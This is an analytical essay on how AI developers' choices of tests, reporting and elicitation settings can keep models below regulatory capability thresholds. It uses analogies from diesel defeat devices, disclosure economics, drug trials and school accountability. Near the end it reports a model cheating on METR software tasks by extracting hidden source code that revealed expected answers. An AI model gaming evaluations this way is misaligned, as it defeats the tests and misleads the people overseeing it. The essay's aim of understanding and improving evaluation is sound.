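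A device's effect on emission controls was hard to measure. Showing that it made them less effective required a comparison, and the parties proposed at least five. One was whether the car would still have passed the test with the device switched off. For one type of exhaust treatment, Cockerill concluded that there was no satisfactory way to measure effectiveness. She also objected that the owners' reading set no minimum reduction in effectiveness, so it would ban a device that weakened a control by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment or two at −10°C, and therefore nearly every diesel car of that generation.

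The law isn't settled. The judge declined to follow several rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, so devices illegal in the EU may be legal in Great Britain, as Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* points out. In August 2026 the owners were applying for permission to appeal.

### The two criteria applied to AI tests

The intent criterion for AI is whether the developer would have chosen the same test under different incentives, for example if the threshold did not exist or if crossing it brought a reward.

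Imagining that the threshold does not exist works well for tests that a developer runs anyway, such as coding benchmarks, but poorly for tests that exist only because of the threshold. Without a rule or commitment requiring it, a company might never have checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, in which case there is no alternative test to compare with the one it ran.

Imagining that the developer is rewarded for a high score avoids that problem, because it would still have to test. If it would then have allowed 50 attempts instead of one, the threshold probably influenced its choice. However, a developer that tests fairly today might exaggerate its results if a high score earned it money, so the difference could come from the imagined reward rather than the threshold. The fairest comparison is probably with a developer that has to test but gains nothing from either a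 high or a low score.

A choice is strategic under the effect criterion if it shifts the result in the developer's favour, whatever the motive. Measuring that shift requires a reference test. For example, a model might score 57 points on the developer's own suite and 66 on an agreed reference suite run with good elicitation. If duties begin at 60, the developer's choice has lowered the result by nine points and kept the duties from applying.

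As in the diesel trial, the result depends heavily on the reference test. Almost any developer's testing would look biased compared with a suite that gives the model every conceivable tool and a thousand attempts. Anyone who uses the effect criterion has to decide what counts as a reasonable test and how large a shift is worth acting on.

### Who can apply each criterion

A court is the best place to judge intent, because it can order a company to hand over documents and question witnesses. It can also draw conclusions from the design of a test, as Cockerill did from the design of a device. But the process is slow and expensive. Mercedes spent £7 million on disclosing more than 670,000 documents, and the 2026 judgment concerned cars built mostly in the 2010s. A court can also consider effect, but it relies on experts to measure it.

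Researchers outside the company rarely see its internal emails, so effect is a more practical criterion than intent. They can run a better test and compare the scores if they have access to the model, or look for a pattern in results from many developers. For example, researchers might retest 20 models and find that the developers' scores were too low for 17 and too high for three. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least 17 of the 20 scores would be too low only about 0.1% of the time. This result would be good evidence that the tests understate capability but weak evidence of intent, because low effort also lowers scores.

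Comparing a developer's own evaluations with each other gives better evidence of motive. If a company allows its model many attempts and good tools on the benchmarks it advertises, but only one attempt and no tools on those that could trigger regulatory duties, lack of skill is not a convincing explanation. Cost might explain the difference if the second kind of test is much more expensive to run.

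A regulator can use both criteria for different decisions. To decide whether duties apply, it needs to know what the model can do, and the developer's motives are mostly irrelevant. If a better test puts the model over the threshold, the regulator can apply the duties without accusing anyone. Motive matters when the regulator considers a fine or decides how far to trust the developer's next report. An authority such as the EU's AI Office, which can both demand information and run its own tests, could in principle investigate either the model's capabilities or the developer's motives.

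### Five hard cases

**A developer runs only cheap public benchmarks.** Judged by intent, this is innocent if the developer would have done the same without a threshold. That is easier to show for a small company that uses cheap benchmarks for everything than for a large one that commissions costly tests of coding but relies on free quizzes for biology. Public benchmarks can understate a model's abilities by missing practical skills that a longer task would reveal, or overstate them if the questions were in the training data. A developer might also choose cheap tests for innocent reasons, learn that they understate its model's abilities, and keep using them. The decision to keep them may well be strategic, even though the original choice was not.

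**A developer removes hazardous biology data from training, and the model scores lower.** If the model really is less able, this is a change to the product and falls outside the definition, even if the developer did it only to avoid the duties. One should therefore check whether the model itself has changed before considering intent. The original score isn't enough to establish this, because a user might be able to restore the missing knowledge by giving the model a few papers to read or by training it further. In that case, testing the model on its own would understate what it can do in practice, and the developer would need to justify testing it only that way. If the developer removed only material that resembles the test questions, the score could also fall much more than the danger does.

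**A developer tests the version with safeguards, although the threshold concerns raw capability.** The effect is fairly easy to measure, because an evaluator can run the same tasks with the safeguards switched off. If the model scores 35 with them and 70 without them, the 35 understates its raw capability. Intent is less clear, because customers use the safeguarded version, and it would be the right one to test if the threshold concerned the remaining risk to the public. A team could make this mistake in good faith, but it is falsifying the result if it knows the difference and presents the 35 as the model's raw capability.

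**A developer stops testing at the first low score.** The effect criterion is hard to apply to a single result here, because the low score may be genuine, and a developer that planned only one run could have reported the same number. The bias comes from the rule for stopping. If each run has a 30% chance of falling below the threshold, a developer that allows up to five runs has an 83% chance of getting at least one score below it. Judging intent means asking whether the developer would also have stopped if the first score had been high. A plan written before testing began would largely answer that, and without one an outsider may never find out. If the developer also withholds the earlier, higher scores, it is reporting selectively as well.

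Suppose a developer switches to a harder test for good scientific reasons, perhaps because the old benchmark contained errors or had become too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones. The model's score drops from 72 to 48, which puts it below the unchanged threshold of 60. The switch counts as strategic if the definition is based on effect, since it favours the developer, but not if the definition is based on intent, provided that the developer would have switched anyway. Timing is useful evidence of intent, because a decision made before anyone had seen the model's scores is much easier to defend than one made a week after a score of 72. Even an innocent switch creates a problem for regulators, because 60 on the new test represents more ability than 60 on the old one. Running both tests on the same model would show how far the threshold has to move.

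## Choosing what is tested and what is reported

A developer that runs several evaluations decides which to include in the suite and which results to report. Either decision can change whether a model meets a regulatory threshold, even if every individual test is sound.

### Reporting the lowest of several scores

Suppose a model's true score is 60 and regulatory duties apply from 55. Any one test will miss the true score by a few points, because its questions happen to suit the model well or badly. If these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, a developer that tests once and reports the result honestly has about a 16% chance of getting a score below 55 and escaping duties that should apply.

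The chance is much higher for a developer that runs five tests and reports only the lowest score. If p is the probability that one test falls below the threshold, the probability that at least one of k independent tests does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 16% and k at 5, this comes to 58%. If the developer had reported the average of the same five tests, the errors would mostly have cancelled out, and the duties would have failed to apply only 1.3% of the time.

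In practice, tests share some of their errors. Five biology exams might all have too few questions on the topic a model knows best, or the same badly written prompt might lower its score on all five. If the model scores above the threshold on one of these tests, it probably will on the others too, so each extra test adds less to the chance of a low score. The table gives the probability that the reported result is below 55, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.5 between them.

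| Tests run | Lowest score, independent | Lowest score, correlated | Average, independent | Average, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% | 8% | 12% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 0.1% | 9% |

If the tests were perfectly correlated, they would all give the same score, and the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them. Correlation also makes averaging less useful, because averaging can't cancel an error that all the tests share.

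A regulator might respond by letting any single high score trigger the duties, but then models below the threshold could trigger them by chance. A model with a true score of 50 should not trigger them, but it has a 16% chance of scoring above 55 on each test. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one such score is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. Developers that test thoroughly would then take on duties they shouldn't have, which gives them a reason to test less. The regulator could compensate by requiring a higher score when there are more tests. With five tests, raising the required score to about 59 would bring the chance of a false trigger back to 16%, but the regulator would need to know how many tests the developer ran.

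A model's overall score also depends on which subjects are tested, so a developer can lower it by leaving out the subjects where the model scores highest, as the company did when it left its biology benchmarks out of its rebuttal. Repeating the remaining tests would not reveal a problem, because their scores are accurate. The regulator would need to judge which subjects the suite should cover.

### When silence gives a bad result away

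An authority that receives one favourable result can wonder whether the developer withheld others. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that this suspicion can be enough to force full disclosure. Milgrom considered an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, that may report or conceal each piece of data but cannot falsify any. If reporting costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect that something is missing, she assumes that the missing data are very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

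Economists call this reasoning unravelling. Imagine five developers whose models have danger scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a regulator that sets each developer's burden according to how dangerous it believes the model to be. If nobody reports, the regulator assumes the average, 60. The developers at 20 and 40 then publish their scores to show that their models are less dangerous than that. The average among the remaining developers is now 80, so the developer at 60 publishes too. That raises the average to 90, and the developer at 80 publishes. Only the developer at 100 is still silent, and the regulator can work out its score.

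If duties apply unless a developer shows that its model is below the threshold, developers with low scores will report them, and the duties will apply to the rest whether or not they report. The EU's rebuttal procedure is similar, because the provider bears the burden of proof.

Unravelling depends on the regulator knowing what evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, and one of his explanations was that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any. In the example above, suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having run the test. A silent developer might have a bad result or no result, so the regulator has to average over both possibilities, which gives about 69. Developers at 20, 40 and 60 still publish if they have results, but those at 80 and 100 are better off staying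 silent and passing for untested.

Many AI evaluations are optional, so Dye's assumption often seems the more realistic one. If a capable model is below the EU's compute threshold, for example, the Commission may not know whether an alarming biology result exists. A formal request for information helps if it asks for every test the developer ran, but it cannot produce results for tests the developer never ran.

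People may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. In laboratory versions of the disclosure game, participants who received no report underestimated how bad the withheld result was, and those with poor results took advantage of this by staying silent. Behaviour moved slowly towards full disclosure when participants learned after each round what the others had withheld, but regulators rarely get that kind of feedback.

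### A test designed to exempt as many models as possible

Even a developer that reports everything can gain by choosing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who decides how to investigate but must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the investigation well, the prosecutor can get her to convict 60% of defendants.

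The same numbers can apply to a developer's choice of test. Suppose 30 models in every 100 are safe, and a regulator exempts a model from duties if it is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. Without a test, the regulator exempts none, because each model has only a 30% chance of being safe. With a perfect test, it exempts the 30 safe ones. But the developer can choose a test that all 30 safe models pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being safe, so the regulator exempts all 60.

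The regulator knows how the test works and reasons correctly, but the developers get all the benefit of the testing. With this test, the regulator is wrong about 30 unsafe models, the same number of errors it would have made by imposing duties on every model, including the 30 safe ones.

A real evaluation could have a similar effect if it detected only unmistakable danger. A developer might, for example, test whether its model can carry out an entire cyberattack without help. No safe model could do this, but many dangerous models couldn't either, so they would pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when a test is designed to best serve the sender, a failing result is conclusive, while a passing result only just persuades the receiver.

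Their result also explains why thresholds give developers a reason to design evaluations this way. The sender gains if the receiver would otherwise decide against the sender and if small changes in her beliefs do not change her decision. A threshold creates those conditions. If the duties apply by default, evidence that makes a regulator slightly more worried does not leave the developer worse off, while evidence that reassures the regulator enough to change the decision removes the duties altogether.

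Requiring stronger evidence reduces the gain. The largest share of models that a developer can get exempted is the share that are safe divided by the probability of safety that the regulator requires. If 30% of models are safe, the developer can get at most 60% exempted when the regulator requires a 50% probability (0.3/0.5), but only 37.5% when it requires 80%. The Commission's requirement that a rebuttal "manifestly" call the presumption into question should have the same effect.

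The example favors the developer by assuming that the developer can fine-tune the test's error rate and that the regulator can't order a better test. But it also assumes that the developer knows no more about its model than the regulator does and can't conceal a result. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) drops the assumption about concealment. In that paper, the sender, who corresponds to the developer, designs a test that sometimes produces no evidence, and can therefore hide a bad result by claiming that the test produced none. When tests often produce no evidence, the sender chooses a pass/fail test that reveals only whether quality is above some level. A regulator should perhaps be wary of a developer that reports "threshold not reached" without the score.

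### What a regulator can learn from selected results

Selected results can be at least as informative as random ones. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees the highest few results from a larger batch with one who sees the same number of results picked at random. Both evaluators know how their results were selected. Whether selection makes the results more informative depends on how the random errors are distributed.

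If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the five scores in the earlier example is on average 5.8 points below the true score. But it varies less than a single random score, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points instead of 5. A regulator that knows there were five tests can therefore add 5.8 points and get a better estimate than it would from a single test. The average of all five scores would be better still, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

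Selection harms the evaluator if the errors have a long tail on the side from which the other party picks. Di Tillio and colleagues use the exponential distribution as their example for a party that picks high results. For a developer that wants low scores, the equivalent would be software that occasionally crashes during a test and turns a 60 into a 20. The lowest of several scores would then depend more on the software than on the model. Selection makes no difference in the intermediate case, the Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve with one longer tail.

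The same reasoning applies to exams. Letting candidates choose their questions can make an exam more informative, because an examiner expects a good answer to a chosen question and learns a lot from a poor one. But this works only if the examiner knows how many questions the candidate could choose from. Similarly, a regulator who mistakes the lowest of five scores for the developer's only score underestimates the model by 5.8 points on average.

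The regulator is worse off when a developer retests until a score lands below the threshold and reports only that score. Statisticians call a sample truncated if it contains only results beyond a fixed cut-off. Di Tillio and colleagues found that truncation harms the evaluator when errors are normally distributed, even though picking the most extreme result from a batch of known size helps. A model with a true score of 60 and one with a true score of 70 can both produce a score below 55 if their developers keep retesting. The second model will need many more attempts, but the regulator doesn't see how many were made.

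### Whether hidden testing ever helps

In economic models, it is not always best for regulators to see every test. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a regulator who must decide whether to leave a product on the market and a company that can test it for safety. Both would withdraw a product they knew to be dangerous, but the regulator requires more confidence than the company does that the product is safe.

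Suppose the regulator wants to be 90% sure that a product is safe, the company needs to be only 60% sure, and both put the probability at 92%. Another test might prove the product dangerous. It might also be inconclusive and lower the probability to 85%, in which case the regulator would withdraw a product that the company still wants to sell. If the regulator sees every test, the company may stop testing to avoid that risk. If testing is private, the company can continue, and withdraw the product if it finds proof of danger. In Herresthal's model, private testing makes both sides better off if their standards are far apart and the regulator initially favours leaving the product on the market. If their standards are close, the company would keep testing even if the regulator saw every test, so secrecy only lets it mislead the regulator.

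*The Whole Truth?* also models a company persuading a regulator, but reaches the opposite result, that the regulator is never better off when the company can suppress evidence. The company in this model already knows the quality of its drug and always wants approval. Private testing can do some good in Herresthal's model because the company learns from its tests and would itself withdraw a bad product.

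An AI developer could resemble either company. If it fears liability, it might hold back a model after an alarming result, as Herresthal's company would. But a developer that is certain to release the model and only wants to avoid the cost of the duties has little reason to act on what it finds in private. Herresthal's argument also assumes the company is free to stop testing, so a regulator that can require a minimum set of tests risks less by making all tests visible.

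Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017) model a firm that risks a fine if it withholds what it has learned about its product. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the firm from investigating its product, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. A rule that punishes AI developers for concealing results but doesn't require testing could lead them to run so few tests that the authority learns little even if they report every result.

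### Selection in drug trials

The best-known measurement of selective reporting comes from medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which companies had registered with the agency, with what medical journals published about those trials.

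The FDA's reviewers considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. The other 36 had negative or questionable results. Three of these were published as negative or questionable, 22 were not published, and 11 were published in a form that, in the opinion of Turner and colleagues, conveyed a positive result. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' apparent effect was about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

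This is strong evidence that reported results can differ greatly from the full set, but not of selection aimed at a legal threshold, because the FDA had all 74 trials when it made its decisions. The people misled were doctors and patients. Turner and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Other cases point more directly to companies. Herresthal mentions accusations that GlaxoSmithKline withheld data linking its antidepressant Paxil to suicidal behaviour in teenagers, and a review by the research network Cochrane that concluded Roche withheld trial data to make its influenza drug Tamiflu look more effective.

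Selection can also happen inside a trial, where counting the published trials would not reveal it. Researchers are supposed to assign patients to the drug or the comparison group at random, but if they can foresee the next assignment, they can steer healthier patients towards the drug. In an earlier presentation of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) cite a 1995 finding by Schulz and colleagues that poor concealment of the assignments increased apparent treatment effects by as much as 41%.

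### The dispute over rats in bisphenol A studies

Toxicology has a closer parallel to the choice of an insensitive test. Bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, can act like the hormone oestrogen, and scientists have argued for decades about whether low doses are harmful. In *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2005) sorted 115 animal studies by funder. They found that 94 of the 104 government-funded studies reported significant effects at low doses, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did.

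Vom Saal and Hughes attributed part of the difference to the animals used. Many of the studies that found no effect had used a strain of Sprague-Dawley rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. If a rat hardly reacts to oestrogen, its failure to react to a chemical that imitates oestrogen is weak evidence that the chemical is safe.

Defenders of the industry's studies reasonably pointed out that toxicologists had long used this strain as a standard laboratory animal, and that the main ones were large and followed official guidelines. Many of the academic studies were small, and other laboratories had trouble repeating some of them. Academic researchers may also find it easier to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, which would widen the gap between academic and industry results even if no company chose an insensitive strain.

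The pattern fits strategic choice but doesn't prove it. Regulators use animal studies to set safe doses, which gives companies a motive, but a laboratory could have picked the strain out of habit. The effect of the choice is easier to check than the motive. Researchers can give some of the animals a known oestrogen as a positive control. If those animals don't respond, a negative result for bisphenol A means little. The AI equivalent is to run a hacking test on a model already known to be good at hacking. If that model scores poorly, a new model's low score doesn't show that it is harmless.

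### Schools near a failing grade

American schools provide better evidence of selecting whose results count in order to meet an official threshold. From the 1990s, several states rated schools on their pupils' test results, and schools that fell below set levels faced consequences. Some pupils' scores did not count, including those of many pupils in special education, so a school could raise its results by moving weak pupils into an exempt category.

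*Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) followed individual pupils in Florida before and after the state introduced its testing system. Schools became significantly more likely to classify pupils from poor families, or pupils who had previously scored badly, as disabled. The change was concentrated in low-income schools that were close to failing under the system.

There is no obvious medical reason for diagnoses to rise mainly among low scorers in schools that were about to fail. One would expect this pattern if the threshold influenced the decisions, since a school far from the threshold has little to gain from excluding a few pupils. A general increase in diagnoses might instead have meant that schools had become better at noticing disabilities.

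Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, did a similar study of Texas, where a school's rating depended partly on the pass rates of separate groups of pupils. They worked out which test exemptions would help each school most and compared these with the changes in its exemption rates. They found a moderate degree of strategic behaviour. Most schools evidently did not reshape their whole test population, even though the rules let them influence it.

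The school studies are more similar to the case of AI thresholds than the drug trials are, because an official consequence depended on the selected result. But they cover thousands of schools that all used the same test. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and they use different tests, so the same statistical comparison would be much harder.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

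AI developers have at least had the chance to choose among several scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, and companies advertise high positions on the leaderboard.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and later publish the score of only one. They identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They also argue mathematically that, because every score contains some random error, the highest of several scores is on average higher than a typical one, even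 if all the models are equally good.

To check this on the real site, they submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four competing models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine competitors in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. The published figures are indeed hard to reconcile, since Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap,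 that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit variants if there was capacity.

The point about overlapping margins is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Even if the two copies are equally good, picking the higher score exploits the random variation that the margins describe. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes per variant would reduce this error, which may be why LMArena's figure is lower.

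LMArena's argument about new votes is stronger. A lucky score doesn't last if people keep testing the model after the company has chosen it. The same would apply to a low score that a developer picked from five evaluations. If a regulator ran one new, independent test on the model with a true score of 60, the result would be below 55 only 16% of the time, however the developer had arrived at its own figure. The site's policy as of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test multiple anonymous variants. But the site marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after release, and companies that show a model before release have to confirm in writing that they will release the same one.

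Singh and many of the co-authors had a competing interest, which they acknowledge, because they worked at Cohere, a rival developer whose models also appear on the site. They documented that Meta and Google ran many private tests under rules that let them choose the highest score. They did not observe either company doing so, because they could not see the scores of other companies' private variants. The companies also wanted high scores for publicity, and no legal duty depended on the result. A developer could use the same method to make a model look less capable, but the study contains no evidence that any has.

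### Benchmarks that leave out the main risks

A developer that prefers reassuring results doesn't need to hide anything if the usual tests barely cover dangerous abilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how far six popular benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice, using an AI model to classify all 194,955 questions. The model's classifications agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

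Only 31 of the questions concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. The classifier counted more than 100,000 questions as tests of a model's tendency to make things up, largely because it included ordinary factual questions.

A company could therefore report results on nearly 200,000 questions and still provide almost no evidence about the abilities that worry regulators most. Only 48 of the questions, or 0.02%, are about cyberattacks and weapons. If the company averaged the scores over all the questions, getting all 48 right instead of all 48 wrong would barely change a model's average.

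The exact counts deserve some caution because MMLU, the largest of the six benchmarks, has whole sections on virology and computer security, and a looser definition of a relevant question would produce higher numbers. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks, which might reveal something about cyber capabilities, and SecureBio, a biology benchmark that their survey found both OpenAI and Anthropic use. The study shows that these six benchmarks are inadequate for assessing the Code's main risks, but it does not show that developers fail to test for those risks.

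This is also not evidence that developers chose these benchmarks to avoid duties. Several are older than the AI Act, and their creators mostly wanted to measure knowledge and reasoning. *AI benchmarking* (2025), a European Commission Joint Research Centre review of about 110 studies, found that many benchmarks fail to measure what they claim to and many have commercial roots. Benchmarks designed to impress customers may discourage thorough self-criticism, which would leave gaps even if no law depended on the results.

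To show that AI developers select tests because of a legal threshold, researchers would need a comparison like the Florida one. They could check whether developers change their evaluation suites after a rule takes effect, and whether they drop demanding tests more often for models that score close to the threshold than for models far from it. Researchers would need a list of every test each developer considered or ran, including those it never reported, because published results alone don't show whether a developer dropped its most alarming test or never thought of running it.

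## Choosing the conditions and effort of the test

Two testers can give the same model the same tasks and get very different scores. One might let it run code, keep notes and try again after a failure, while the other allows a single attempt without tools. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, the time allowed, the version of the model, whether its safeguards are on, and what the testers count as a success. A developer can therefore lower a result without leaving out a test or withholding a score.

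### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the best performance a model could achieve on a test minus the performance the testers measured. If a model could score 68 and its developer measures 52, the gap is 16 points.

Nobody knows a model's best achievable score for certain, but the best score obtained so far sets a minimum for how far a lower score falls short of it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that with a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The best public scaffold got 62.2% from the same model, so the lower score was at least 29 points below the best achievable. Some of that gain might not carry over to other work, because the best scaffolds often include prompts written for a specific benchmark.

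The known gap can also grow after a release. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind warns that someone may discover a new technique once a model is in wide use and reveal that the developer released it without sufficient safeguards. It cites a 2024 project in which Glazunov and Brand used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to improve performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

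Google DeepMind counts only as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make when it judges what is achievable with a model. The gap between what a test finds and what is achievable therefore depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. A test with modest tools might come close to what a lone amateur could get from a model but fall far short of what a government hacking team could get.

### How many failures rule out an ability

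Suppose a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time. A developer that stops after three attempts has a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no success, compared with 3% (0.7¹⁰) for a developer that makes ten attempts.

Even ten failures in a row are fairly weak evidence. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, the success rate p at which that many failures would happen only 5% of the time. For ten failures,

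(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The result is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time. This matters because people who want to misuse a model can keep trying. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts if the true success rate equals the upper bound.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 20 attempts |
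|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.7% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

These figures apply only if the attempts are independent and the conditions stay the same. If a model fails because it lacks a tool, even 299 failures show only that it can't do the task without that tool.

### Larger budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so a token limit works rather like a time limit in an exam. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of raising this limit. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks.

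| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

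The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. A small budget is also not suspicious in itself. In the table, a budget more than 600 times larger barely improved the models' scores on HealthBench.

The two software benchmarks show small gains partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about the same research, reports that performance on both rises by about 25% when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Readers therefore need to know the starting point to interpret a reported gain from better elicitation.

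McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit several answers within each attempt. This raised the average score on every benchmark, from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it did not. Whether a safety test should give the model this feedback depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may not discover a mistake until an experiment fails.

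The token budget makes a large difference in hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reported that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. It warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. On those figures, each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If regulatory duties began at a 20% success rate, the model would reach that rate at about 14 million tokens, but a developer that stopped testing at 10 million would report 17.5%.

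Newer models also benefit more from large budgets than older ones do. A developer that keeps the same budget may therefore understate each new model's capabilities by more than it did the last one's, even if it never changes the test.

But a low token limit can be sensible for some purposes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare them over time, and acknowledged that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeeded so often that AISI could not estimate how long a task they could handle. The limited results let AISI measure a trend, but a regulator should not use them to conclude that a model lacks an ability.

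### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Developers complain about weak elicitation when it makes their products look bad. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's score of only 7.8% to the official harness, the software connecting the model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game's record when the record grew too long.

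OpenAI changed both settings: it kept the reasoning, and it replaced old material with a summary (called compaction) instead of cutting the record off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had chosen a plain harness as its standard so that it could compare models from different companies under the same conditions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with the standard harness and with one that keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second test was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

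The results also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Astra scored as low as 17.5% with the standard harness at a low reasoning setting, but 96.7% with the other harness even with reasoning switched off. A tester who could choose both the harness and the reasoning setting could therefore describe the conditions truthfully and still report a score as low as 17.5% or as high as 99.9% for the same model on the same games.

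The standard harness makes sense for ranking models, but a regulator who wants to know what users can do with Astra should prefer the higher score, because it comes from the settings OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI also recommends evaluations that match real-world use.

Mixing the two conditions makes comparisons misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The same mistake in an EU rebuttal could distort the comparison with the most advanced models.

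### Three time horizons for one model

A test's result can also depend on how the testers score it afterwards. The research organisation METR measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

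Suppose a developer's duties began when its model reached a time horizon of 40 hours. No rule uses that figure, but it shows how much the treatment of cheating could matter.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported | Yes |

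Each of these ways to score cheating is defensible. Counting a stolen answer as a failure makes sense because the model has not shown that it can do the task, but this may understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding these attempts avoids both overstating and understating ability, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks. Counting them as successes is the hardest to justify when measuring software skills, though a regulator worried about hacking might find the cheating itself informative.

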